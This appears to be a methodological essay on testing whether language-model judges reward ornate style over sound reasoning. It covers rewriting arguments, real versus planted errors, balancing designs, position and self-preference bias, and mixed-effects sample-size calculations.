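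## How closely rewritten arguments resemble real ones

Few real arguments resemble the Northgate examples. People leave out premises they expect others to accept, mix several styles in one paragraph, and make mistakes that no experimenter planted. These habits make matching harder. An experimenter can't keep a premise the same in two versions if readers disagree about what the premise is, and can't produce a version with only one flaw if the original already has several. Tidying the argument solves these problems, but a judge's scores on tidy arguments may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

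### Writing down the missing premise

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give an everyday example: the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. As stated, the argument is invalid, because the report could predict rain on a day when you are staying indoors. But hardly anyone would call it bad reasoning, since listeners easily supply the missing step.

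An experimenter who wants a reasoning pair may write the missing step down in order to have something to break:

| Version | Text | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| As people say it | The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. | What is missing, and whether it is reasonable |
| Premise stated | If the weather report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella. The weather report predicts rain. So you should take an umbrella. | Whether the conclusion follows from the two premises |
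| Premise reversed | If you should take an umbrella, the weather report predicts rain. So you should take an umbrella. | Whether the conclusion follows from the two premises |

The last two versions make a good reasoning pair, but they change the judge's task. With the original, the judge must decide whether a forecast is a good enough reason to carry an umbrella, which takes some knowledge of rain and people. In the second version, that question becomes whether the first premise is true, which a judge asked only about validity can ignore. Nobody would say the third version, so a judge might reject it for its oddness.

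The same method can make bad arguments valid. "The weather report predicts rain, so you should sell your car" becomes valid with the added premise "If the weather report predicts rain, you should sell your car." Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, point out that this works for any argument. Making an argument valid therefore doesn't show that the added premise is the one the speaker had in mind.

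Stating a premise can also make an argument less persuasive. One of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples is a person who doesn't want the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility, and readers are more likely to question it once it is stated. They also describe research on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters largely did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied, but resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright. If ornate prose works partly by keeping readers from noticing a missing premise, an experimenter who states the premise first may find little effect of ornament.

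Leaving the gap open is also a problem, because people disagree about what belongs in it. Pastor and Oostdijk had trained annotators check 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration for missing premises or conclusions that took a side on those topics. By majority vote, 34% of the tweets had one, usually a premise. The share among arguments could be quite different, since many tweets contain no argument and the annotators ignored uncontroversial gaps. Agreement on whether anything was missing was only moderate, at 0.516 after correction for chance. Even annotators who agreed that a premise was missing sometimes had different premises in mind.

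One compromise is to leave the premise out of the argument and put the background in the judge's instructions, for example "Assume that the listener is about to walk to work and wants to stay dry." The argument still reads naturally, and judges are more likely to fill the gap in the same way. But the instructions draw attention to the gap, which could weaken any effect that depends on readers overlooking it.

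### Mistakes that nobody planted

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested whether judges handle real mistakes as well as artificial ones. They collected 224 handwritten answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. They then had several small language models answer the same problems in the role of a student, which gave another 224 answers. Human experts scored both sets against a step-by-step marking scheme, and so did four language models acting as judges. The table shows how often each judge's score was at least two points away from the expert's:

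| Judge | Model-written answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' answers. Vague marking schemes probably don't explain this, because a second expert rescored 50 of those answers and never differed from the first by two points or more.

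The models' mistakes also resembled one another more than the students' did. When Mao and colleagues converted each mistake into a numerical representation of its meaning, the average distance between a model's mistake and its nearest neighbors was 65% of the distance for students. The choice of models explains part of this, since the figure was 85% without the answers from the Qwen family.

Gemini may also have misjudged students' answers because they were untidily written. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 student answers that Gemini had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them in a textbook style, with standard notation, numbered steps and formal wording. The rewriter was told to keep every error and omission, and did not see the exam problem, which made it harder to correct anything by accident. After rewriting, Gemini's scores for 64 of the 72 answers (88.9%) still differed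 from the expert's by at least two points, and only two scores matched exactly.

Untidy presentation was therefore probably not the main reason for these failures. More generally, a judge can look reliable on artificial mistakes but be much less reliable on real ones, even when those are neatly presented.

The result is less informative about how much style matters. Some of the eight answers that improved might have done so anyway if Gemini had graded the originals again, and Mao and colleagues report no repeat grading to rule this out. The count could also have missed an effect of style, since an answer whose score went from nine points off to three would still count as a failure.

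Some evidence also suggests that the rewriting produced strange text. Mao and colleagues applied a similar rewrite to individual steps in students' mistaken reasoning, then measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The rewrite was meant to make the steps look more like a model's work, but perplexity rose roughly threefold to sixteenfold, depending on the model. They conclude that the students' reasoning stays hard for models to predict in any format. Another possibility is that the rewritten steps resembled neither a student's writing nor a model's.

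In some cases the judge found the mistake but differed from the expert on how many points to deduct. Gemini identified one student's error in simplifying a function but gave 11 points out of 14, because much of the later work was reasonable given the error, while the expert gave 2. Another student cited the law of cosines and wrote down the correct side lengths without the algebra in between. Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9. People supply the missing step in the umbrella argument in much the same way, but this marking scheme gave points only for written steps.

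None of this shows whether persuasive prose sways judges. The students weren't trying to persuade anyone, and the rewrites made their answers tidier but not more forceful. Gemini had already misjudged all 72 answers. A test of persuasion would start with flawed answers that the judge scores correctly, then add confident or ornate wording to see whether the scores rise.

The models in *RealMath-Eval* made their mistakes while trying to solve the problems. Errors planted on purpose may be even less realistic. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into scientific papers, and required each error to fit its context and be detectable from the text alone. That rule is sensible for a test of reasoning, but it excludes the many real errors that can only be recognized with outside knowledge.

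Two other studies found that planted errors are easier to detect. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every automated review system tested did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on planted contradictions. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 147 errors from published corrections. Its F1 score for picking out the sentences with errors was only 10.6%, far below its results on artificial errors. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 100%.)

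### The same advocate with and without the real arguments

Researchers can avoid rewriting by changing what the writer knows. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) did this with 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judges (also language models, some tested at two levels of reasoning) then read the facts and one argument from each side, and decided who should win.

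The choice of advocate strongly affected who won. In the most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge, even though advocates were assigned to sides at random.

To find out whether content was responsible, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the parties had made in the real case. In the most direct test, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. The table shows how often the advocate with the summary won:

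| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 54.4% |

The advocate with the summary came out ahead in all eight comparisons, but only the 68.0% result was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same 15 cases and only two advocates, so the evidence is weaker than the 0.4% suggests. The summary seems to have helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, perhaps because GPT-5.1, the stronger advocate, was already making the best points without it.

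These arguments are more natural than matched rewrites in one important way. Each advocate wrote its whole case and chose what to emphasize and what to leave out, and nobody planted a flaw or edited the case to resemble the opposing one.

The drawback is that the summary can change any aspect of an advocate's argument. An advocate that has read it might make better points, make more of them, order them differently or sound more confident. The summary also covers the other side's arguments, so the advocate can answer them in advance. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving an advocate more information, and Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of legal content from that of rhetorical form.

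There is also no agreed standard for which arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by choosing at random. Like the language-model judges, both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest overall. The language-model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest.

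An experimenter could regain some control over style by having another model rewrite both arguments in the same plain prose. If the advocate with the summary still did better, its advantage would more likely come from content than from style. Rewriting would bring back its usual problems, but the experimenter could still compare the results with those for the original arguments.

### Checking rewrites against real arguments

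Experimenters who use rewrites can ask people how natural they sound. The raters shouldn't know which texts are rewrites, and they should also rate some untouched arguments, because real writing doesn't always sound natural. In *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed an important sentence from each of thousands of arguments by learners of English, using a language model to avoid deletions that left an obvious break. Three members of the team then rated 50 untouched and 50 shortened arguments from 1 (artificial) to 3 (natural). The untouched arguments averaged 2.28 and the shortened ones 2.22. Ten of the shortened arguments counted as artificial, but so did nine of the untouched ones, so the editing probably wasn't the main cause.

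With so few arguments, the true drop in naturalness could still be as large as about 0.35 points. The raters were also checking their own team's work, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which arguments had been rewritten. Deletions that looked natural often didn't weaken the argument as intended. In a separate check, five English speakers compared 200 shortened arguments with the originals and found that only 61% were weaker.

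A single question about naturalness may not be enough. For *Beyond Imitation*, people rated 50 of the planted contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighboring sentences, but that only 8% were obviously AI-generated. Asking only whether a machine had written the text would have missed most of the contradictions that didn't fit.

Artificial errors can seem natural and still be unrepresentative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written programs for students' work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the real ones. But two kinds of error made up 68% of the models' mistakes, while 28% of the students' programs had errors that didn't fit any named category. The artificial errors seemed plausible partly because each looked like a single textbook mistake.

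The style of rewritten arguments should also be compared with that of real texts. The low-confidence papers of Macharla Vasu and colleagues have more than 13 hedges per 1,000 words. If 95% of real arguments on a topic had fewer than eight, such rewrites would test a style that judges rarely see. Measuring how extreme they are would require knowing how much hedging varies among unaltered papers. Chen and Eger's study of parliamentary and other arguments comes closer to this check, because readers compared the emotion in each heightened argument with that in a naturally emotional one.

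Keeping each feature within its normal range doesn't guarantee a realistic combination. People who write in a grand style may also hedge less and use longer sentences. A rewrite that adds only grandeur isolates one feature, as it should, but may produce a combination that hardly anyone writes.

Experimenters can also have people write some of the versions. If ornate versions by people and by a model have similar effects on a judge, those effects are less likely to come from a quirk of the model's writing. *RealMath-Eval* and the study of Java programs compared human and artificial work in this way, but for errors rather than style.

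The most demanding check is to predict how a judge will score unedited arguments. Suppose matched pairs show that ornament adds 0.5 points to a judge's score and good reasoning adds 2. The experimenter then collects unedited arguments and has other people classify their style and reasoning. Plain, well-reasoned arguments should score about 1.5 points higher on average than ornate, badly reasoned ones. If they don't, the judge may treat real arguments differently, or the unedited arguments may differ in something else, such as length. Singh's test of fallacy detectors on arguments mostly from Reddit is a related check, but it measured whether training on matched pairs carried over to those arguments, not whether an effect of style carried over.

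The results of Mao and colleagues allow a rougher version of this check. The four judges ranked almost the same on the model-written answers as on the students' answers, and only Gemini and Qwen swapped positions. But the model-written answers were a poor guide to how often each judge failed on the students' answers, where Gemini's failure rate was 15.9 percentage points higher and DeepSeek's only 5.3 points higher. Artificial errors may therefore be more useful for comparing judges than for estimating how often each will be wrong, though four judges are too few to be sure.

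## Balancing topics, rewriters, judges and order

Even natural-sounding arguments can give a misleading result if the experimenter distributes them unevenly. If most of the ornate texts defend popular causes, for example, ornament will seem more persuasive than it is. Besides balancing plausibility within reasoning pairs, an experimenter has to balance five other things across the styles:

| Feature | What can go wrong |
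|---|---|
| Topic and side | The ornate texts defend conclusions that the judges already accept |
| Rewriter | A better writer produces the ornate texts |
| Judge | The more generous judges get the ornate texts |
| Position | The ornate text always comes first, and the judge favors whatever comes first |
| Label | The judge learns who wrote the ornate text but not who wrote the plain one |

### A Latin square for human judges

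To keep the purpose of the experiment hidden, each person should read only one version of an argument. A Latin square, which is a grid where every entry appears once in each row and once in each column, makes this possible. Here, four equal groups of people read arguments about four local issues:

| | Library hours | Parking charges | School uniforms | Bus routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Plain valid | Ornate valid | Plain invalid | Ornate invalid |
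| **Group 2** | Ornate valid | Plain invalid | Ornate invalid | Plain valid |
| **Group 3** | Plain invalid | Ornate invalid | Plain valid | Ornate valid |
| **Group 4** | Ornate invalid | Plain valid | Ornate valid | Plain invalid |

Everyone sees each topic once and each condition once. With eight topics, the experimenter can repeat the pattern so that everyone sees each condition twice.

Suppose people like the library argument and give every version of it 2 extra points. Each condition appears once in the library column, so all four condition averages rise by half a point and the differences between them stay the same. An unusually generous group doesn't change those differences either, because each row also contains all four conditions.

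If everyone read the topics from left to right, three of the four groups would read an ornate valid argument immediately after a plain valid one, and the contrast might affect their scores. Shuffling the topics for each person avoids this.

All versions of an argument take the same side, so a judge's opinion on a topic such as library hours can't create a style effect by itself. But ornament may work better on judges who already agree with that side. To allow for this, the experimenter can write arguments for both sides of each topic and run the square twice, switching every topic to the other side the second time. Each judge still reads only one side of each topic.

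A Latin square balances topic and style only across groups. Someone in Group 1 reads a plain valid argument about the library and an ornate valid one about parking, so the difference between that person's two scores reflects both topic and style. Separating the two effects requires averaging across all four groups, and those averages become unbalanced if many people drop out of one group.

### When the judge has no memory

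A Latin square is unnecessary when the judge is a language model whose calls share no memory, because the model can judge all 16 texts in separate calls. The experimenter can then compare styles within the same topic and the same judge. This advantage disappears if several texts go into one prompt or one continuing conversation.

A thousand calls to one model measure precisely how that model treats those texts but, unlike the judgments of a thousand people, reveal little about other judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared ten models using different prompts and rating scales, and the choice of model was the largest source of variation on both tasks. On the classification task, switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, compared with 28.9 points for using detailed prompts.

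Repeated calls are still useful for measuring how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a framework that tests model judges for 12 kinds of bias. It includes asking a judge to make the same comparison twice. On a set of 439 comparisons, the six judges changed their verdicts 7.5% to 14.4% of the time.

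These repeats help show how much of a judge's apparent sensitivity to order could be random variation. When Ye and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, ChatGPT changed its verdict 43.4% of the time, far more than the 9.4% on repeats. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict 18.2% of the time when the order was reversed and 14.4% on repeats, so random variation could account for most of its apparent sensitivity to order. Both models are now old, but the same comparison is just as necessary with new ones.

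### Judging every pair in both orders

A judge choosing between two arguments may favor the first or second position, so the standard protection is to present every pair in both orders. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), an October study of moral argumentation, counts a pair as resolved only if the judge picks the same argument both times. Otherwise it records a tie if the judge declared one, or a presentation flip if the winner changed with the order.

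They tested two versions of Google's Gemma 4 on 15,000 pairs of short arguments, 1,000 on each of 15 topics. Crowd workers had already rated the arguments, so the researchers could check whether the judges preferred the same ones. The last column multiplies the share of resolved pairs by the share of those that matched the crowd:

| Judge | Resolved | Presentation flips | Ties | Resolved pairs that match the crowd | All pairs resolved and matching |
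|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (4B) | 66.5% | 29.9% | 3.6% | 78.5% | 52% |
| Larger (31B) | 89.3% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 80.4% | 72% |

The two judges look almost equally good on the pairs they resolved, but the larger one agreed with the crowd in both orders much more often overall. It also flipped less often when the crowd's preference was stronger, on 16.6% of pairs with only a slight preference and 2.6% of pairs with a very strong one. The smaller judge still flipped on 22.7% of the pairs with a very strong preference.

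Discarding unresolved pairs could distort a comparison of style and reasoning. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked about logic and rhetoric separately, the smaller judge left the most pairs unresolved on logic and the fewest on rhetoric, while the larger judge did the opposite. Experimenters should therefore report the share of unresolved pairs separately for style pairs and reasoning pairs.

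A consistent judge can still be wrong, since one that always picked the ornate argument would resolve every style pair. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller model to write arguments that it would prefer as a judge. After this training, reversing the options in ambiguous moral dilemmas changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

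Order swapping can also hide a judge's preference about style. Suppose a judge gives 2 extra points to whichever argument comes first and 1 extra point to an ornate one. The ornate argument wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second, so the pair counts as unresolved and the judge seems to have no preference. Scores would reveal the preference, because the ornate argument leads by 3 points in one order and trails by 1 in the other, for an average lead of 1 point.

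Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a panel of judges for which this was a serious concern. Four open model families judged pairs of answers, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability $p$ whatever its position, and the two verdicts are independent, then

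$$P(\text{winner changes}) = 2p(1-p) \le \frac{1}{2}$$

A rate above 50% means position is affecting the verdicts. The Gemma 2 judge's rate was 78.8%, so order swapping left few pairs that could reveal its other preferences.

### Polishing both answers

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report eight conditions separately for each judge, including position. To test the effect of style, they had GPT-4o polish both the right and the wrong answer to a question. For pairs from an existing benchmark, they gave GPT-4o each answer separately with the same instruction, to preserve the balance of style between them. In their own benchmark, polished texts also had to stay within 20% of the original length.

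A judge passes only by choosing the right answer both before and after polishing. Polishing both answers gives a judge who simply likes polish no reason to switch. The test instead detects whether polish makes an error harder to notice, which is the interaction in a crossed design. The length test, by contrast, pads only the wrong answer, which produces a kind of conflict pair.

Requiring both verdicts to be right prevents a judge from getting credit for being consistently wrong. This is especially important for order swapping in this benchmark because the right answer always comes first in the original order, so a judge who always picked the first answer would score 100% without the swap and 0% with it.

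But the rule also makes it hard to tell sensitivity to style from poor reasoning. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the style test 84.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 15.9%. Other figures in the paper imply that GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer on only about 27% of these pairs in the first place, so most of its failures can't be due to polish. Li and colleagues had chosen the pairs because at least one of the seven judges got them wrong.

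The judges' scores depended on which model wrote the texts. When a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated part of the benchmark, the judges scored up to 40 percentage points lower, even though the errors were rated as equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed similar on four of the five conditions that the team could compare. A single rewriter may therefore be enough to find the best of several judges, but not to estimate how often that judge will fail on another writer's texts.

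### Models that judge their own rewrites

A model may also favor text that it wrote itself. CALM tested this by comparing the score that a model gave its own answers with the score that other models gave the same answers:

$$\text{error rate} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{score from the model itself}}{\text{score from other models}}\right|$$

Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 on average and the other models gave them 6.58, for an error rate of 16.1%. ChatGPT had an error rate of 8.9%, but it scored its own answers lower than the others did, at 5.21 against 5.72. The error rate is an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference. Ye and colleagues recommended using separate models to generate and judge answers, and for most of their tests they used four models only as writers.

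CALM's comparison has another problem, because a model that scores its own answers highly may score everyone's answers highly. The invented scores below show how to separate these explanations. Judge A is 1 point more generous than Judge B, Model A's texts are half a point better than Model B's, and each model adds half a point to its own work:

| | Judged by Model A | Judged by Model B |
|---|---|---|
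| **Written by Model A** | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| **Written by Model B** | 6.0 | 5.5 |

In Judge A's scores, Model A seems to favor itself by 1 point, but half of that comes from the better quality of its texts. In the scores for Model A's texts, the apparent bias is 1.5 points, but most of that comes from Judge A's higher scoring overall. Comparing the average score judges give their own texts, 6.25, with the average they give the other model's texts, 5.75, cancels both effects because each writer and each judge appears once in each average. The remaining difference of half a point is the true bias.

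Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from other models in their own family, as when one Qwen model judges a larger one, and found that the result depended heavily on the comparison used. When they compared how each judge treated different families' answers, Qwen appeared to favor its own family by 16.0 percentage points and Yi by −0.4. These numbers mostly reflected answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, judges from all four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

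Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. The effect appeared even though no model in the study judged its own text, so choosing a different model from the same family is not a reliable safeguard.

Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models favored themselves. Lenient judging can't explain this, because every judge had to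 assign the same eight ranks.

The judges may not have recognized their own writing. A model that favors a treatment is likely to recommend it when writing and approve of it when judging. This would be as much of a problem for a test of reasoning as self-recognition, because a model that misses a flaw while writing an argument may miss it again while judging.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that none of three model families showed a detectable preference for its own answers. The study compared how judges and people scored three models' answers to the same questions, then removed any effect that judges from other families shared. Because findings differ between studies, experimenters need to measure the bias in their own materials instead of using another study's estimate.

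A judge's preference for its own writing cancels out of a style comparison if the same model wrote both the plain and the ornate version and the judge favors both equally, but not if a person wrote the plain version or the judge's preference is stronger for its own ornate writing. The best protection is to have every rewriter produce every version and every judge score them all. The experimenter can then calculate the style effect for each combination of rewriter and judge and see whether it changes when the two are the same model.

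### Labels can change scores too

Judges respond to what they are told about authorship as well as to the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with materials in which the models could not show a writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

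In the label experiment, the judge saw a selection described as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The description was true half of the time. The average scores were as follows:

| | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually the judge's own** | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| **Actually another model's** | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The real source made almost no difference, partly because Chae and colleagues had matched the selections using each judge's earlier scores.

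The simplest precaution is to remove all labels. If the experiment needs them, some should be false, and each label should appear equally often with every style, so that the experimenter can separate the label's effect from the text's.

### Letting the style effect vary

Once the experimenter has scores from several topics, rewriters and judges, a mixed-effects model can analyze them together. It estimates the average effect of style and how much that effect varies:

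$$\text{score} = \alpha + a_t + a_r + a_j + (\beta + b_t + b_r + b_j)S + \gamma V - \delta SV + \text{error}$$

Here $S$ is ½ for an ornate text and −½ for a plain one, and $V$ is ½ for a valid argument and −½ for an invalid one. The overall average is $\alpha$, and the three $a$ terms adjust for topics, rewriters and judges whose scores are generally higher or lower. The coefficient $\beta$ is the style effect, $\gamma$ is the reasoning effect and $\delta$ is their interaction, as in the two-by-two formulas for a crossed design.

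The three $b$ terms are the important addition because they let the effect of ornament vary by topic, rewriter and judge. Statisticians call the $a$ terms random intercepts and the $b$ terms random slopes. A fuller model would also let the effect of reasoning vary, and would include position and whether the rewriter and judge are the same model.

Leaving out the $b$ terms can make a result look far more certain than it is. In a separate experiment without labels, Chae and colleagues first fitted a model with only random intercepts and estimated that the ten judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher than others' (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). When they let this preference vary by judge, it was no longer statistically significant.

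The preference had a standard deviation of at least 0.41 points between judges, so the average over ten judges has a standard error of roughly $0.41/\sqrt{10} = 0.13$ or more. The narrow confidence interval implies a standard error of only about 0.03. Two judges who gave nearly the same scores to everything produced most of the apparent effect.

With only one rewriter, the model can't separate $b_r$ from $\beta$, so we can't tell whether the experiment measured the effect of ornament in general or of that rewriter's ornament. Two or three rewriters are enough to reveal a large disagreement but too few to estimate how much rewriters vary in general, so it is better to report a separate style effect for each.

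### Why messages are a sample

Researchers usually treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a larger population but often forget that the texts are a sample too. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this criticism of language research in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). If an experiment uses a few words to study nouns in general, testing more people makes the result more precise for those words, but it may still not hold for other nouns.

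Jackson and Jacobs (1983), in *Generalizing about Messages*, extended the argument to communication research. They proposed testing many messages in one experiment and treating them as a random factor, which means estimating how much the effect varies from message to message. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues that this is more dependable and efficient than the rival proposal of testing one message per study and combining the studies later.

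According to *The Messages Replication Factor* (1994), whether to treat topics as fixed or random was still controversial. One reasonable objection to treating them as random is that experimenters rarely draw their topics at random from a defined population. But treating topics as fixed doesn't solve this problem, because it limits the conclusion to the topics tested, and experimenters usually want to draw conclusions about other topics too.

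Later evidence suggests that the variation is large. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message, such as telling a story instead of giving statistics. The typical average effect was small, a correlation of about 0.10. For each variation, they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range where a new study's effect is likely to fall. 93% of these intervals included both positive and negative effects, so the version that was better on average could easily be worse in a new study.

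These studies differed in their audiences and procedures as well as their messages, so topic can't account for all of the variation. But an experimenter who tests ornament on one topic can't assume that the effect will have the same direction on another.

### How many topics are enough?

Suppose that ornament's effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.8$ points, and that individual scores also have a random error of $\sigma = 1.0$. If $T$ is the number of topics and $n$ is the number of judgments per style, spread evenly across topics, the standard error of the average style effect is

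$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With 10 topics and 500 judgments per style, this is $\sqrt{0.064 + 0.004} \approx 0.26$. With 50 topics and the same number of judgments, it is $\sqrt{0.0128 + 0.004} \approx 0.13$.

| Topics | Judgments per style | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.13 |

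Collecting ten times as many judgments on the same 10 topics barely improves precision. Fifty topics with one judgment of each version give a more precise result than 10 topics with 500 judgments of each.

An analysis that ignored topics would give a standard error of 0.06 in every row with 500 judgments. A measured style effect of 0.3 points would then appear to be almost five standard errors from zero. With 10 topics, it is actually only 1.2 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

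The standard deviation of 0.8 is invented, and the number of topics needed depends heavily on it. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* estimates the variation between messages as a fraction of the average message's effect. Its best guess is 0.4, though the median in three studies of political videos was 0.95. The invented judge described earlier had a style effect of 1.5 points, so a standard deviation of 0.8 gives a fraction of 0.53, between these two values. The comparison is rough because those studies measured the persuasive effects of whole messages, whereas a style effect is the difference between two versions of one message.

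A pilot study on a dozen or more topics can provide a better estimate. The experimenter can then simulate the full experiment many times with different numbers of topics and judges, as *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* explains, and see how often it would detect an effect. For reaction-time experiments, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. That number won't transfer directly to ratings of arguments, but their precision also depends on the numbers of both judges and topics.

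The number of judges imposes a similar limit. If the style effect also varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.5, four judges add $0.5^2/4 = 0.0625$ under the square root. The standard error with 50 topics then rises from 0.13 to 0.28, and even an unlimited number of topics could not bring it below 0.25. An experimenter interested only in those four judges can leave this term out, but drawing conclusions about language models in general requires testing more judges.
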